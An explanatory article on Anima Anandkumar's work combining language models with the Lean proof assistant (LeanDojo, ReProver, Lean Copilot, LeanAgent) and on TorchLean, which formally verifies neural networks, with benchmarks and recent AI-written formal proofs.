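# Anima Anandkumar on Lean theorem proving and verifiable AI

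## Lean, and what Anandkumar says it can do for AI

Anima Anandkumar is the Bren Professor of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Most of her research applies AI to science, especially to physical processes such as weather and fluid flow. Since 2023, her group has also combined neural networks with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code that a computer can check. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), with Anandkumar as senior author, brought neural networks themselves into Lean.

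Her case for this work starts from the problem of hallucination in language models. They generate text by predicting what comes next, and some of it is plausible but false. In a mathematical proof, a hallucination is a lemma (a smaller theorem used along the way) that does not exist, or a step that does not follow. A tired human reader can miss either. In formal verification, someone writes a specification of exactly what a program, design or argument must satisfy, and a computer checks a proof that it meets the specification.

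### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. For several years he and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, were the only people adding code to it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. It is now the most widely used proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and check the logic.

The following code states that the order of addition makes no difference, and then proves it.

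```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that for any natural numbers a and b, a + b equals b + a. The second line proves it by applying an already established theorem, `Nat.add_comm`, to a and b. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. Just as a language that expects a number will reject a piece of text, Lean will reject anything after `:=` except a proof of a + b = b + a. Lean checks the proof by computing its type. `Nat.add_comm` gives n + m = m + n for any n and m. Substituting a for n and b for m gives a + b = b + a, which matches the first line.

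Suppose a language model offers `Nat.add_assoc a b` for the same goal. That is a true theorem, but it concerns the grouping of three numbers: (n + m) + k = n + (m + k). Applied to a and b, it yields (a + b) + k = a + (b + k) for every k. This is a different statement from the goal, so the types don't match and Lean rejects the line with an error. A model might also make up a premise with a plausible name, such as `Nat.add_mirror`. Lean finds no theorem by that name and stops. Or the model might write out its invented lemma as a new theorem. Lean then requires a proof of the lemma too, and if the lemma is false, no proof of it will check, however persuasive the lemma sounds to a human.

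A user can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry` where a proof should go, or by declaring a statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both can be detected, since Lean prints a warning for `sorry` and has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The developers' guidance on validating proofs, in *The Lean Language Reference*, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from possibly malicious ones, which need extra checks.

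Lean does not check whether a statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, defines a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 make the statement false. The definition still compiles because it only introduces the statement, but no proof of the statement can compile.

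### Tactics, the kernel and mathlib

Most interesting proofs are longer than one line, and users write them with tactics, which are commands that each carry out one step and change the list of goals left to prove. In *AI + Science*, a set of slides for the US National AI Advisory Committee, Anandkumar (2024) used the short example of a proof that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of a number and itself is that number.

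| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `gcd n n = n` |
| `cases n` | `gcd 0 0 = 0` and `gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1` |
| `unfold gcd` | `gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1` |
| `unfold gcd` | `gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1` |
| `rewrite mod_self` | `gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1` |
| `apply gcd_zero_left` | none |

The tactic `cases n` splits the problem into two cases, one where n is 0 and one where n is one more than some number k. `unfold gcd` replaces gcd with its definition. This proves the first case, and in the second it produces a remainder, written with the % sign. The premise `mod_self` is the fact that a number divided by itself leaves remainder 0. The last fact needed is the premise `gcd_zero_left`, that the gcd of 0 and a number is the number.

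Anandkumar's slide placed this proof alongside text and genomes, under the heading "Idea generation with AI". The proof fits there because a model trained to predict the next word can also predict the next tactic, given the current goal. The slide presents the theorem prover as a source of ideas and emphasizes Lean's role as a checker less.

Tactics can be elaborate programs, and any user can write new ones, so Lean does not depend on their being right. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, which is the proof spelled out in Lean's basic logical language, and a small core program called the kernel checks the term. *The Lean Language Reference* explains that the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The same is true when a language model writes the tactics. However large and erratic the model is, the kernel checks its candidate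 proofs the same way it checks any others. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk on proofs as infrastructure for AI and science, added that users can export a finished proof and check it with several independent kernels.

Nothing comparable checks the kernel when a user relies on it alone. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, notes that anyone who relies on an exported proof also places some trust in the operating system and the hardware. Without the export, users also trust the parser and the other parts of Lean that turn their code into proof terms. The kernel can have bugs too. Xena links to an August 2026 postmortem of one that affected soundness, the property that the kernel accepts only what follows from the axioms.

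Premises such as `mod_self` come from libraries, mainly mathlib, a shared collection of formal definitions and theorems. By de Moura's count in May 2026, it had passed 270,000 theorems and 750 contributors. Once a lemma is in the library, anyone can use it without checking it again. At a two-week workshop in New York in June 2025, participants completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common among larger numbers. The theorem is old, but the Simons Foundation points out that later users can build on the lemmas behind it. The foundation also says researchers can trust AI-generated proofs of lemmas without worrying about hallucination. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who helped lead the workshop, told the foundation that Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but can't judge whether the result matters.

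Lean handles programs as well as theorems, because definitions and proofs share one language. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura described a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. He said the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

### Anandkumar on proof and guarantees

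Anandkumar was asking for proof in place of testing before she publicly tied the idea to Lean. In August 2023, on ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, she talked about algorithms with guarantees but did not mention Lean. Her main example was robotic surgery. She said a few successful test cases would not convince anybody to use an AI system in live operations, and that developers should design it so that "we can prove that it is going to do the things we expect". She applied the same standard to self-driving cars and drones, and thought that work on such demanding cases would help bring "trustworthy AI in all domains".

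Anandkumar also accepted evidence other than proof. Earlier in the same conversation, she said that parts of deep learning are hard to analyze with mathematical rigor but may still work, and that careful empirical work "is as strong as any theoretical work". She thinks the field needs both theory and experiment.

Scientific American's *Mathematicians’ Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent*, published in 2024 and reissued in a special edition in 2025, describes a "copilot" from Anandkumar's lab, a language model that suggests proof steps inside Lean. The user clicks a button and picks from several tactic suggestions that appear at the side of the screen. Anandkumar told the magazine that these suggestions "will all be correct". The model does produce wrong suggestions, but Lean screens them out. "Correct" here means that Lean accepts the step, which may still not lead to a proof.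 Martin Hairer, a mathematician not involved in the project, agreed that "there's no trust issue" with Lean. He attributed its slow adoption to the work of entering every detail as code, which he expects AI to take over.

Robert Joseph George, a researcher in her group, used similar language in an April 2025 talk on the lab's Lean projects at a mathematics workshop. In his slides, *Verified Mathematical Reasoning with Lean and Large Language Models* (2025), he presented the copilot's proof search as free of hallucination, with correctness guaranteed. The talk's abstract, *Verified Mathematical Reasoning with Lean and Language Models* (2025), adds the broader goal of taking formal verification beyond pure mathematics, with early efforts in scientific domains.

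Caltech used the phrase in its own publicity in the first half of 2026, when a notice called LeanDojo, the group's 2023 toolkit for connecting language models to Lean, the first open-source framework for "hallucination-free mathematical reasoning". The wording is Caltech's; the one sentence the notice quotes from Anandkumar is about combining AI reasoning systems with mathematical understanding. The notice was about a collaboration with the physicist and mathematician Sergei Gukov on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open problem in group theory that the two groups had formalized in Lean. It also describes TorchLean as extending formal verification to neural networks that control machines or model physics.

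In August 2026 Anandkumar discussed TorchLean on the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*. The hosts thought it was valuable for proving bounds on what a network can output, and gave the example of a network in the control loop of a fusion reactor. Anandkumar described her own approach more modestly, saying she wants to take the things that work in deep learning and "make them a bit more principled".

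### Her other diagnosis: no physical grounding

Besides the argument from proof, Anandkumar has another explanation for why language models go wrong, which she has given more often in recent interviews. "One source of hallucination is that they don't understand the physical world", she said in August 2024 in *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), an interview with Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. A language model can explain how to play tennis but cannot play it. It looks up a forecast when asked for tomorrow's weather, because it cannot simulate the atmosphere. If asked for a better aircraft wing, it may offer an interesting shape that would not fly.

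As a remedy, she proposed training models on simulations and measurements of real phenomena as well as on text and images. Her main tool for this is the neural operator, a kind of network she helped develop. An ordinary image model works on a fixed grid of pixels, while a neural operator represents its data as continuous functions, so it can take measurements at one resolution and make predictions at another. Shaastra's interview also covered a model from her group, about the size of the early language model GPT-2, that learned to solve several families of equations at once, including those for fluid flow, heat transfer and waves. It did better than models trained on only one family.

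She returned to the theme in October 2026 in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), though without using the word hallucination. Anandkumar, who co-founded Accelerated Understanding, a start-up that builds models for physics, said language models "lack that physical grounding and understanding" and cannot predict an experiment's result in a physically valid way. Her example was a medical catheter with small triangular shapes inside to stop bacteria from moving upstream. Her team compared designs in simulation, printed and tested the best one, and reported a hundredfold drop in bacterial contamination. Two weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, she again criticized the industry's preoccupation with chatbots and agents, as the Hindustan Times' *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026) reported.

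The two accounts concern different errors. Lean needs no physics to catch an invalid step in a proof, but it doesn't change the model that made the mistake. It can't check a sketch of a wing until someone writes the relevant physics and the requirement on the wing as formal statements. Training on physics changes the model and should make good designs more likely, but it produces no proof, and the evidence for the catheter came from the laboratory.

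### The narrow claim and the broad claim

One narrow claim Anandkumar and her colleagues make about Lean is that a proof accepted by its kernel contains no false step. More exactly, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, provided the kernel works as intended. This is true of a finished proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Anandkumar's remark about the copilot applies the same idea to single steps. Caltech's phrase "hallucination-free" also fits the narrow claim, as long as it refers only to proofs that pass the check and not to the model's failed attempts.

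The broad claim is that formal proof offers a route to trustworthy AI, with guarantees that cover the behaviour of a surgical robot, a car or a reactor controller. Anandkumar described this ambition on ACM ByteCast without mentioning Lean, and her group later used Lean to pursue it. Getting from the narrow claim to the broad one requires someone to specify in Lean what the system should do, represent the system there too, and prove that it meets the specification. In pure mathematics, where the language-model tools began, the theorem itself is all that matters. TorchLean is her group's attempt at the harder task of proving theorems about neural networks.

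## LeanDojo, Lean Copilot and LeanAgent: language models that write Lean proofs

The Caltech group's work with Lean started in pure mathematics. By 2023 several teams had trained language models to write proofs for Lean and similar proof assistants, but outsiders could not rerun these provers or build on them. When Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) wrote *LeanDojo*, with Anandkumar as senior author, they knew of no such prover that was open source. The existing provers had all been trained on private data, some depended on custom-built software, and training could take thousands of GPU days (GPUs are the chips used to train most neural networks). LeanDojo was a free alternative that included a toolkit for connecting models to Lean, a benchmark, and a prover called ReProver that took five days to train on one GPU.

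### What LeanDojo extracts from Lean

Mathlib contains tens of thousands of human-written proofs, but their source code omits much of what a model needs to learn from them. The source of the gcd proof in the previous section, for example, lists five tactics, starting with `cases n`, but not the goals that remain after each one. Lean computes those goals only when it runs the proof, and shows them on screen to the person writing it. LeanDojo runs each proof and records the state before and after every tactic. A state consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for proving them. Each state, paired with the tactic a human chose there, becomes a training example.

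LeanDojo also records which premises each proof uses. Proofs usually refer to a premise by a short name such as `mod_self`, and Lean infers from the context that this means `nat.mod_self`. Lean could not export that information, so Yang and colleagues modified it to log each premise's full name and where it is defined and used. They used the modified version only to collect data and still checked proofs with ordinary Lean, so their changes could not make it accept a bad proof.

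The LeanDojo benchmark, built from mathlib, has 98,734 theorems, 217,776 tactics and 130,262 premises. About 59% of the tactics use at least one premise, so a prover that picks premises badly will fail often.

### How a model sends a tactic

A model works with Lean through two commands. The first, `initialize`, takes a theorem and returns its starting state as text. The second, `run_tac`, takes a state and a tactic, runs the tactic in Lean and returns the result. Suppose the current goal in the gcd proof is `gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1`. If the model sends `rewrite mod_self`, it receives a new state with the goal `gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1`. If it then sends `apply gcd_zero_left`, no goals remain and LeanDojo reports success. LeanDojo returns an error if a tactic does not apply, takes too long or names a nonexistent premise.

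Yang and colleagues wrote that theorem proving leaves "no room for the model to hallucinate". In practice, when the model makes up a premise, Lean returns an error message and the prover tries another tactic.

The error messages have to be correct. An earlier tool, lean-gym, rejected 21.1% of correct human-written proofs because it set up the theorem's context slightly wrong. In one case, the name `read` referred to a different definition from the one the proof's author meant. LeanDojo cut the rate to 1.4%. Rejecting correct proofs makes a prover look weaker than it is and gives incorrect feedback to any model that learns from Lean, though it doesn't let false theorems through.

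### ReProver, step by step

Mathlib is far too large to fit into a language model's input. Earlier provers took only the current proof state as input, so they had to memorize the names of useful premises during training and were likely to fail when a proof needed a lemma that no training proof had used. ReProver (Retrieval-Augmented Prover) instead searches the library for relevant premises at each step.

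A proof can use only premises that appear earlier in the same file or in imported files. LeanDojo first identifies these, reducing the candidates from the library's 130,262 premises to an average of 33,160.

A neural network called an encoder then turns the current state, s, into a vector (a list of numbers), f(s). It has already done the same for each premise, p. ReProver ranks the premises by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

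cos(s, p) = f(s) · f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖)

In the gcd example, the encoder should give `mod_self` a vector close to that of the state containing `(k + 1) % (k + 1)`. It learns this from human proofs. Training pushes the similarity between a state and a premise towards 1 if a person used the premise in that state, and towards 0 for other premises in the sample. In early experiments the network often confused the right premise with others from the same file, such as `mod_lt`, which is also about remainders. So Yang and colleagues included wrong premises from the same file in the training examples.

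ReProver adds the 100 highest-ranked premises to the text of the state and cuts the result to a fixed length. A second network, the tactic generator, produces several candidate tactics from this text. These tactics can use retrieved premises or ones the network learned during training.

LeanDojo runs the candidates. Those that work lead to new states, which form a tree with the original theorem at its root. ReProver explores the tree by best-first search, continuing from whichever state looks most promising. It stops when it finds a complete proof or runs out of time.

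The retrieval step worked only moderately well. When Yang and colleagues tested it on theorems held out at random, the ten top-ranked premises included 38.4% of those the human author had used. The figure for BM25, a standard keyword search method, was 17.2%.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar premises

A common way to test a prover is to hold out some theorems at random and train on the rest. Mathlib makes this test too easy because it often has blocks of near-identical theorems. One file on quaternions (a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers) contains two neighbouring lemmas with the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set, a model can prove the other by copying the proof.

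Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Both quaternion lemmas depend on `conj_mul`, so they have to go into the same set. Each split had 2,000 test theorems, and each prover got one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem.

| Method | Random split | Unseen-premise split |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
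| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| `tidy` (rule-based) | 23.8% | 5.3% |

ReProver did best on both splits, but retrieval accounted for only three to four percentage points of its score. Most of its lead over GPT-4 remained without retrieval, so it probably came from training on human tactics. GPT-4 had no such preparation, although some of the test proofs may have been in its training data. It received each state and proposed 35 tactics.

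Every method's score fell by about half or more on the second split. Memorization can't explain the whole drop, because `tidy`, a rule-based mathlib tactic that learns nothing from the training set, fell from 23.8% to 5.3%. The theorems in the second split must also be harder, probably in part because all their proofs need a premise, while many in the random split need none.

ReProver also proved 33 olympiad-style problems and 39 undergraduate exercises that had no Lean proofs in the collections it was tested on. These were good results for 2023 from a model with 299 million parameters, which was small even then.

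### Lean Copilot

LeanDojo was a research tool that ran models outside Lean, and it was little help to a mathematician in the middle of a proof. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) brought ReProver into the editor. This is the copilot that Anandkumar described to Scientific American.

Most software for running neural networks is in Python. Calling it from Lean means sending messages between two programs, which is slow and takes extra setup. But part of Lean is written in C++, and Lean programs can call C++ functions directly. Song and colleagues wrapped the language model in a C++ function that takes and returns text, then linked it to Lean so that the model runs inside Lean, even on a laptop without a GPU. Users can also connect a different model or run one on a server.

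Lean Copilot offers three tools, which users call in the same way as ordinary tactics:

- `suggest_tactics` proposes the next step. It tries each of the model's suggestions on the current goal and drops any that cause an error. Suggestions that finish the proof appear in green, and the others in blue with the goals they would leave.
- `search_proof` looks for a complete proof. It builds on aesop, an existing Lean tool that searches with a fixed set of rules, and adds tactics that the model generates for each goal.
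- `select_premises` lists premises that may be relevant, using ReProver's vectors. Lean can't test whether a premise is useful, so the tool shows what each one states, or its code and the module to import if the current file does not yet have access to it.

*Towards Large Language Models as Copilots for Theorem Proving in Lean*, a workshop paper by Song, Yang and Anandkumar, demonstrated `suggest_tactics` on the gcd theorem. The user starts with `cases n`, as before, and then types `dsimp`, which simplifies by unfolding definitions. Calling `suggest_tactics` then brings up four suggestions. One of them, `simp`, simplifies the goal with facts from the library and completes the proof. Clicking it replaces the call with `simp`. The user still has to think of splitting into cases, but doesn't have to recall the premises used in the longer proof.

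To measure how much work the tools save, Song and colleagues tested them on all 168 theorems in the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* that have tactic proofs. These proofs average 5.85 steps. In place of a human user, a script entered the textbook's steps one at a time and checked after each whether a tool could finish the proof.

| Tool | Steps entered by hand | Theorems proved with no help | Average share of steps automated |
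|---|---|---|---|
| `search_proof` | 2.08 | 63.7% | 74.2% |
| `suggest_tactics` | 3.10 | 45.2% | 58.3% |
| aesop | 3.86 | 24.4% | 40.1% |

The last column gives a two-step proof as much weight as a 26-step one. When all steps count equally, `search_proof` automated about 64% of them and aesop about 34%, so both did better on shorter proofs. Performance also varied widely between topics. `search_proof` completed one 19-step proof on its own, while aesop had to be given the first 18 steps, but it saved no steps on the four theorems in the section on convergence of sequences.

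The comparison put aesop at some disadvantage, because Song and colleagues tested it with its default rules, while users can add rules suited to their problem. The simulated user was also unusually capable, since it always had access to the textbook's next step. A real beginner might benefit more from a suggestion, or might accept a valid step that doesn't help finish the proof.

### LeanAgent and the Andrews–Curtis conjecture

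ReProver was trained on mathlib, which in 2024 covered mostly undergraduate mathematics, and it did poorly on projects about more advanced topics. Retraining a network on new material tends to make it worse at the old, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *LeanAgent* (Kumarappan, Tiwari et al., 2025) dealt with this by training ReProver's retriever on one Lean project after another, starting with those that had the most easy theorems. It made only one pass through each project so that the new material would not overwrite the old. Across 23 projects, LeanAgent proved 155 statements that their authors had left unproved, marked with `sorry`. The success rates for each project imply that most of these, 99, came from a collection of olympiad-style problems rather than from research, and that the original ReProver could prove 127 statements in the same projects. LeanAgent also found seven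 "exploits" in a project led by the mathematician Terence Tao. Five were proofs of unfinished theorems whose authors had typed 0 = 1 as a placeholder. Since 0 = 1 is false, any such proof must rely on a false assumption somewhere in the project.

The group's project with Sergei Gukov applied language models and Lean to the Andrews–Curtis conjecture. According to *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture*, provers that did well on competition problems failed on this conjecture. The researchers wrote a program that turns solutions of individual cases into Lean proofs, used language models to find reusable theorems in those proofs, and gave the theorems to a search agent. In all, they ruled out 753 potential counterexamples.

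### Lean proving in late 2026

The scores above are now out of date. Specialized provers kept improving for some time. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presented one of them as the best open-source prover, and LeanDojo's first author, Kaiyu Yang, contributed to that prover. But general-purpose models now write long Lean proofs too, working as agents that write code, run Lean, read the errors and try again.

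In May 2026, *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* reported that one such agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, in which a strong model only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest.

Agents have also formalized some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, reported that Claude had finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun the project in 2024 with a multi-year grant. Claude's proof is about 14 million lines long. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) gave a formal proof of that theorem, which is about three-dimensional spaces, and stated it using only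 definitions from mathlib. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, lists OpenAI's Lean proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, published in July.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both had Lean proofs. The hypothesis, from 1999, concerns a puzzle with switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists, must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Many other results about which problems computers can't solve quickly relied on it.

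The proof was hard for people to follow. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, led an outside team that worked to understand and present OpenAI's result, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the two researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article in China Science Daily. The team rewrote it before publication and planned to follow it with a fully readable proof. Lean can't check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, and Anthropic used AI models to compare the two, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

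LeanDojo's most lasting idea has been the exchange with Lean. Today's agents still propose something, receive an error or a new goal, and revise. Lean-gym offered this exchange earlier, but LeanDojo made it reliable. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes formal mathematics as an environment for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with Lean's compiler as "an incorruptible referee".

Searching the library for premises is also still in use, including in the group's own successor toolkit, *LeanDojo-v2*, which Hsiang, Adkisson and colleagues designed to cover everything from data extraction to an editor. Its page on the Python package index, PyPI's *LeanDojo-v2*, lists retrieval and connections to outside models among its features. Memorization also remains a concern, and open problems now offer a stricter test than the unseen-premise split because they should have no published proof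 to copy. ReProver's design, a small model trained only on human tactics and proposing one step at a time, has not kept up with the general-purpose agents.

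## TorchLean: proving facts about neural networks

LeanDojo uses Lean to check what a neural network writes, so it doesn't matter how the network works. TorchLean represents the network itself in Lean. A theorem can then state, for example, that a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. There are too many such images to test one by one.

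Other tools already prove facts of this kind, and their developers compare them in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. Many of these tools analyse an exported copy of the network, which may not behave like the original. George and colleagues built TorchLean to address this weakness.

### The running network and the verified network

Many researchers build and train networks in PyTorch, a Python library. To verify a network, they export it to a file, and the verifier uses its own definitions of the operations listed in the file.

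Suppose one layer slides a 3×3 filter over a 28×28 image, moving two pixels at a time. The filter has to hang over an edge, so the layer pads the image with zeros. Some software pads all four sides, and some pads only the right and the bottom. The output is 14×14 either way, so the mismatch doesn't cause a crash, but the filter's positions differ by one pixel. If the training program pads one way and the verifier pads the other way, the verifier can issue a valid certificate of robustness for a different network from the one that was trained.

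Arithmetic causes a similar problem. Many proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1. Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, the GPU version of the verifier PyRAT lacks the numerical guarantees of the CPU version.

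George and colleagues give other examples. A faulty mask can give a language model access to later words while it predicts earlier ones. A formula for class probabilities can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic even though an algebraically equivalent one does not. In such cases the program may still run and produce plausible output.

### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean users define a network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's. This one has two inputs, one linear layer and a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0:

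```
def tiny :=
  nn.Sequential![nn.linear 2 1, nn.op .relu]
```

The dimensions of each tensor (an array of numbers) are part of its type. If a PyTorch program subtracts a list of 4 targets from a 4×1 table of predictions, PyTorch copies values to make the shapes fit and returns a 4×4 table. In TorchLean the list and the table have different types, so Lean rejects the subtraction. Types would not catch the padding error, though, because both versions output 14×14.

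TorchLean relies on a shared computation graph. Each node records an operation, its settings (including any padding), the nodes it takes input from, and the shape of its output. A Lean definition fixes what each operation means. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute gradients and derive bounds, so these three steps can't silently use different padding.

The graph still has to match the program it came from. George and colleagues proved that it does only for a restricted class of TorchLean programs. For models imported from Python, TorchLean checks that the graph is well formed but doesn't prove that it matches the original, according to the project's README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*. A padding error could still get in during import.

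Users can evaluate the same graph with different kinds of numbers. If the linear layer of `tiny` has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the network computes ReLU(2x − y + 0.5) for inputs x and y.

| Kind of number | What each node holds | Output of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | an exact value | 2.3 at x = 1.1, y = 0.4 |
| 32-bit floats | a value rounded after each step | about 2.3000002 at the same point |
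| Intervals | a lowest and a highest value | [1.7, 2.3] for x in [0.9, 1.1] and y in [0.4, 0.6] |
| Affine bounds | linear functions of the inputs, one below the value and one above | 2x − y + 0.5 from both sides, for the same ranges |

The 32-bit result is slightly higher than exact arithmetic allows for these inputs. The computer stores 1.1 as a slightly larger number, then rounds the final sum up. Such a small error rarely matters, but a proof about real numbers doesn't cover it.

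Lean's built-in floating-point operations run in outside code, so the kernel can't reason about them. George and colleagues therefore wrote their own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean. They proved that its basic operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. This lets them add up the rounding errors across a whole graph.

### The theorem on backpropagation

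Training changes a network's weights according to the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each weight or input changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the graph. Programmers usually trust it because people have tested it heavily. George and colleagues proved it correct for graphs in TorchLean:

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

Here G is the function the graph computes, and DG(x) is its derivative at x, a matrix showing how each output changes with each input. The vector s weights each output in the quantity being differentiated. With a single output and s = 1, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient.

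For `tiny` at x = 1 and y = 0.5, the ReLU receives 2, which is positive, so it passes the starting value of 1 back unchanged. Multiplying by the weights gives 2 for x and −1 for y, the correct derivatives of 2x − y + 0.5.

The theorem applies only if the graph is well typed, the numbers are real, and every operation has a proved derivative rule. Some rules hold only at certain points. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so the theorem does not cover `tiny` at x = 0 and y = 0.5, where the ReLU receives exactly 0. A logarithm needs a positive input, and a maximum must not have a tie.

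The proof applies the chain rule one node at a time, so anyone who adds an operation only has to prove the rule for that operation. The paper did not cover complete GPT-style models. By November 2026, TorchLean had derivative proofs for every operator that takes a fixed number of inputs, covering all 166 of their numerical inputs. These proofs also apply over the real numbers and have similar conditions. A correct gradient doesn't guarantee that training will find a good network.

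### Interval and affine bounds

The interval in the table comes from one pass through the graph. If x lies in [0.9, 1.1] and y in [0.4, 0.6], then 2x lies in [1.8, 2.2] and −y in [−0.6, −0.4]. Adding the lower ends and 0.5 gives 1.7, and adding the upper ends and 0.5 gives 2.3. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves the interval unchanged.

George and colleagues proved that if every input to a graph lies in its starting interval, the value of every node lies in the interval this method computes for it. The proof covers any graph built from a supported set of operations. It goes through the nodes in order, showing that when a node's inputs are within their intervals, the rule for its operation guarantees that its output is too.

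Intervals are always safe but can be much too wide. For example, (x + 1) − x is always 1, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. This is too wide because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of x separately. To get 0, x would have to be 0 in the first place it appears and 1 in the second. The documentation of another Lean project, LeanCert's *Verified DeepPoly ReLU Relaxation*, illustrates this "dependency problem" with x − x, which intervals can't reduce to 0.

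Affine bounds keep track of x by writing the first part as 1·x + 1. Subtracting x then leaves 0·x + 1, which is exactly 1. CROWN, a 2018 method, bounds networks this way. Its lead author, Huan Zhang, also co-authored TorchLean.

This matters for classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the highest. In an example from *Verification*, a chapter of TorchLean's guide, the scores are x and x − 0.1, with x in [0, 1], so the first class always wins by 0.1. Interval bounds put the scores in [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], which do not rule out the first class losing by 0.9. With affine bounds, the x cancels, giving the correct margin of 0.1. The interval result is inconclusive, and the TorchLean tutorial warns readers not to take such a failure to mean that the model is unsafe.

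A ReLU is harder to bound when its input, z, can be either negative or positive, because the range of inputs then includes the bend in its graph. CROWN encloses the bend between two straight lines. For z in [−1, 2], the upper line is ⅔(z + 1), which meets the ReLU at both ends. The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. The best α depends on the rest of the network, and a variant called α-CROWN searches for it. Another variant, β-CROWN, splits the set of inputs into pieces. If z = x − 0.5 and x lies in [0, 1], splitting at x = 0.5 leaves one piece where the ReLU always outputs 0 and another where it always outputs z, so neither needs an approximation.

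### Checking an outside solver's certificate

Searching for good slopes and splits takes a lot of computation, and specialised Python tools do it better than TorchLean. TorchLean can use their results without trusting the search. The solver writes a certificate listing each node's claimed interval and affine bounds, the slopes it chose, and any ReLUs it treats as always on or always off. Lean then goes through the graph in order, recomputes each node's bounds from those of its inputs, and rejects the certificate if the bounds don't match.

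For example, a certificate may treat a ReLU as always on when its input lies in [−1, 2]. Lean rejects this because the input could be negative. If the interval were [0.3, 2], Lean would accept the claim and treat the ReLU as passing its input through unchanged.

Lean checks some certificates less thoroughly. When a solver splits the inputs into many pieces, it may export only the final bound for each piece. According to the TorchLean tutorial, Lean then checks that each piece lies inside the original region and that one of its stated bounds passes the required threshold, but it doesn't recompute the bounds. George and colleagues also said in the paper that they did not yet check that the splitting was complete, so anyone relying on such a certificate still has to trust the solver.

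Lean can also check the output of a model without analysing the model. The guide uses WildDet3D as an example, a vision model from the research institute Ai2 that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in photographs. Lean recomputes where a box would appear in the image and checks that it is in front of the camera and within the frame. This method works for a model of any size, but it proves only that the geometry is consistent, not that the box contains the right object.

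### Experiments on small networks

George and colleagues' main robustness test used a linear classifier with about 650 parameters for 8×8 images of handwritten digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, Lean confirmed that changing every pixel value by up to 0.02 could not change the label. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

They also tried 30 problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark on larger digit classifiers, which have a few hundred thousand parameters.

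| Method | Properties proved, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 2.4 s |
| CROWN, in Lean | 6 | 13.2 s |
| CROWN, in Lean, with slopes from an outside solver | 6 | 8.0 s |
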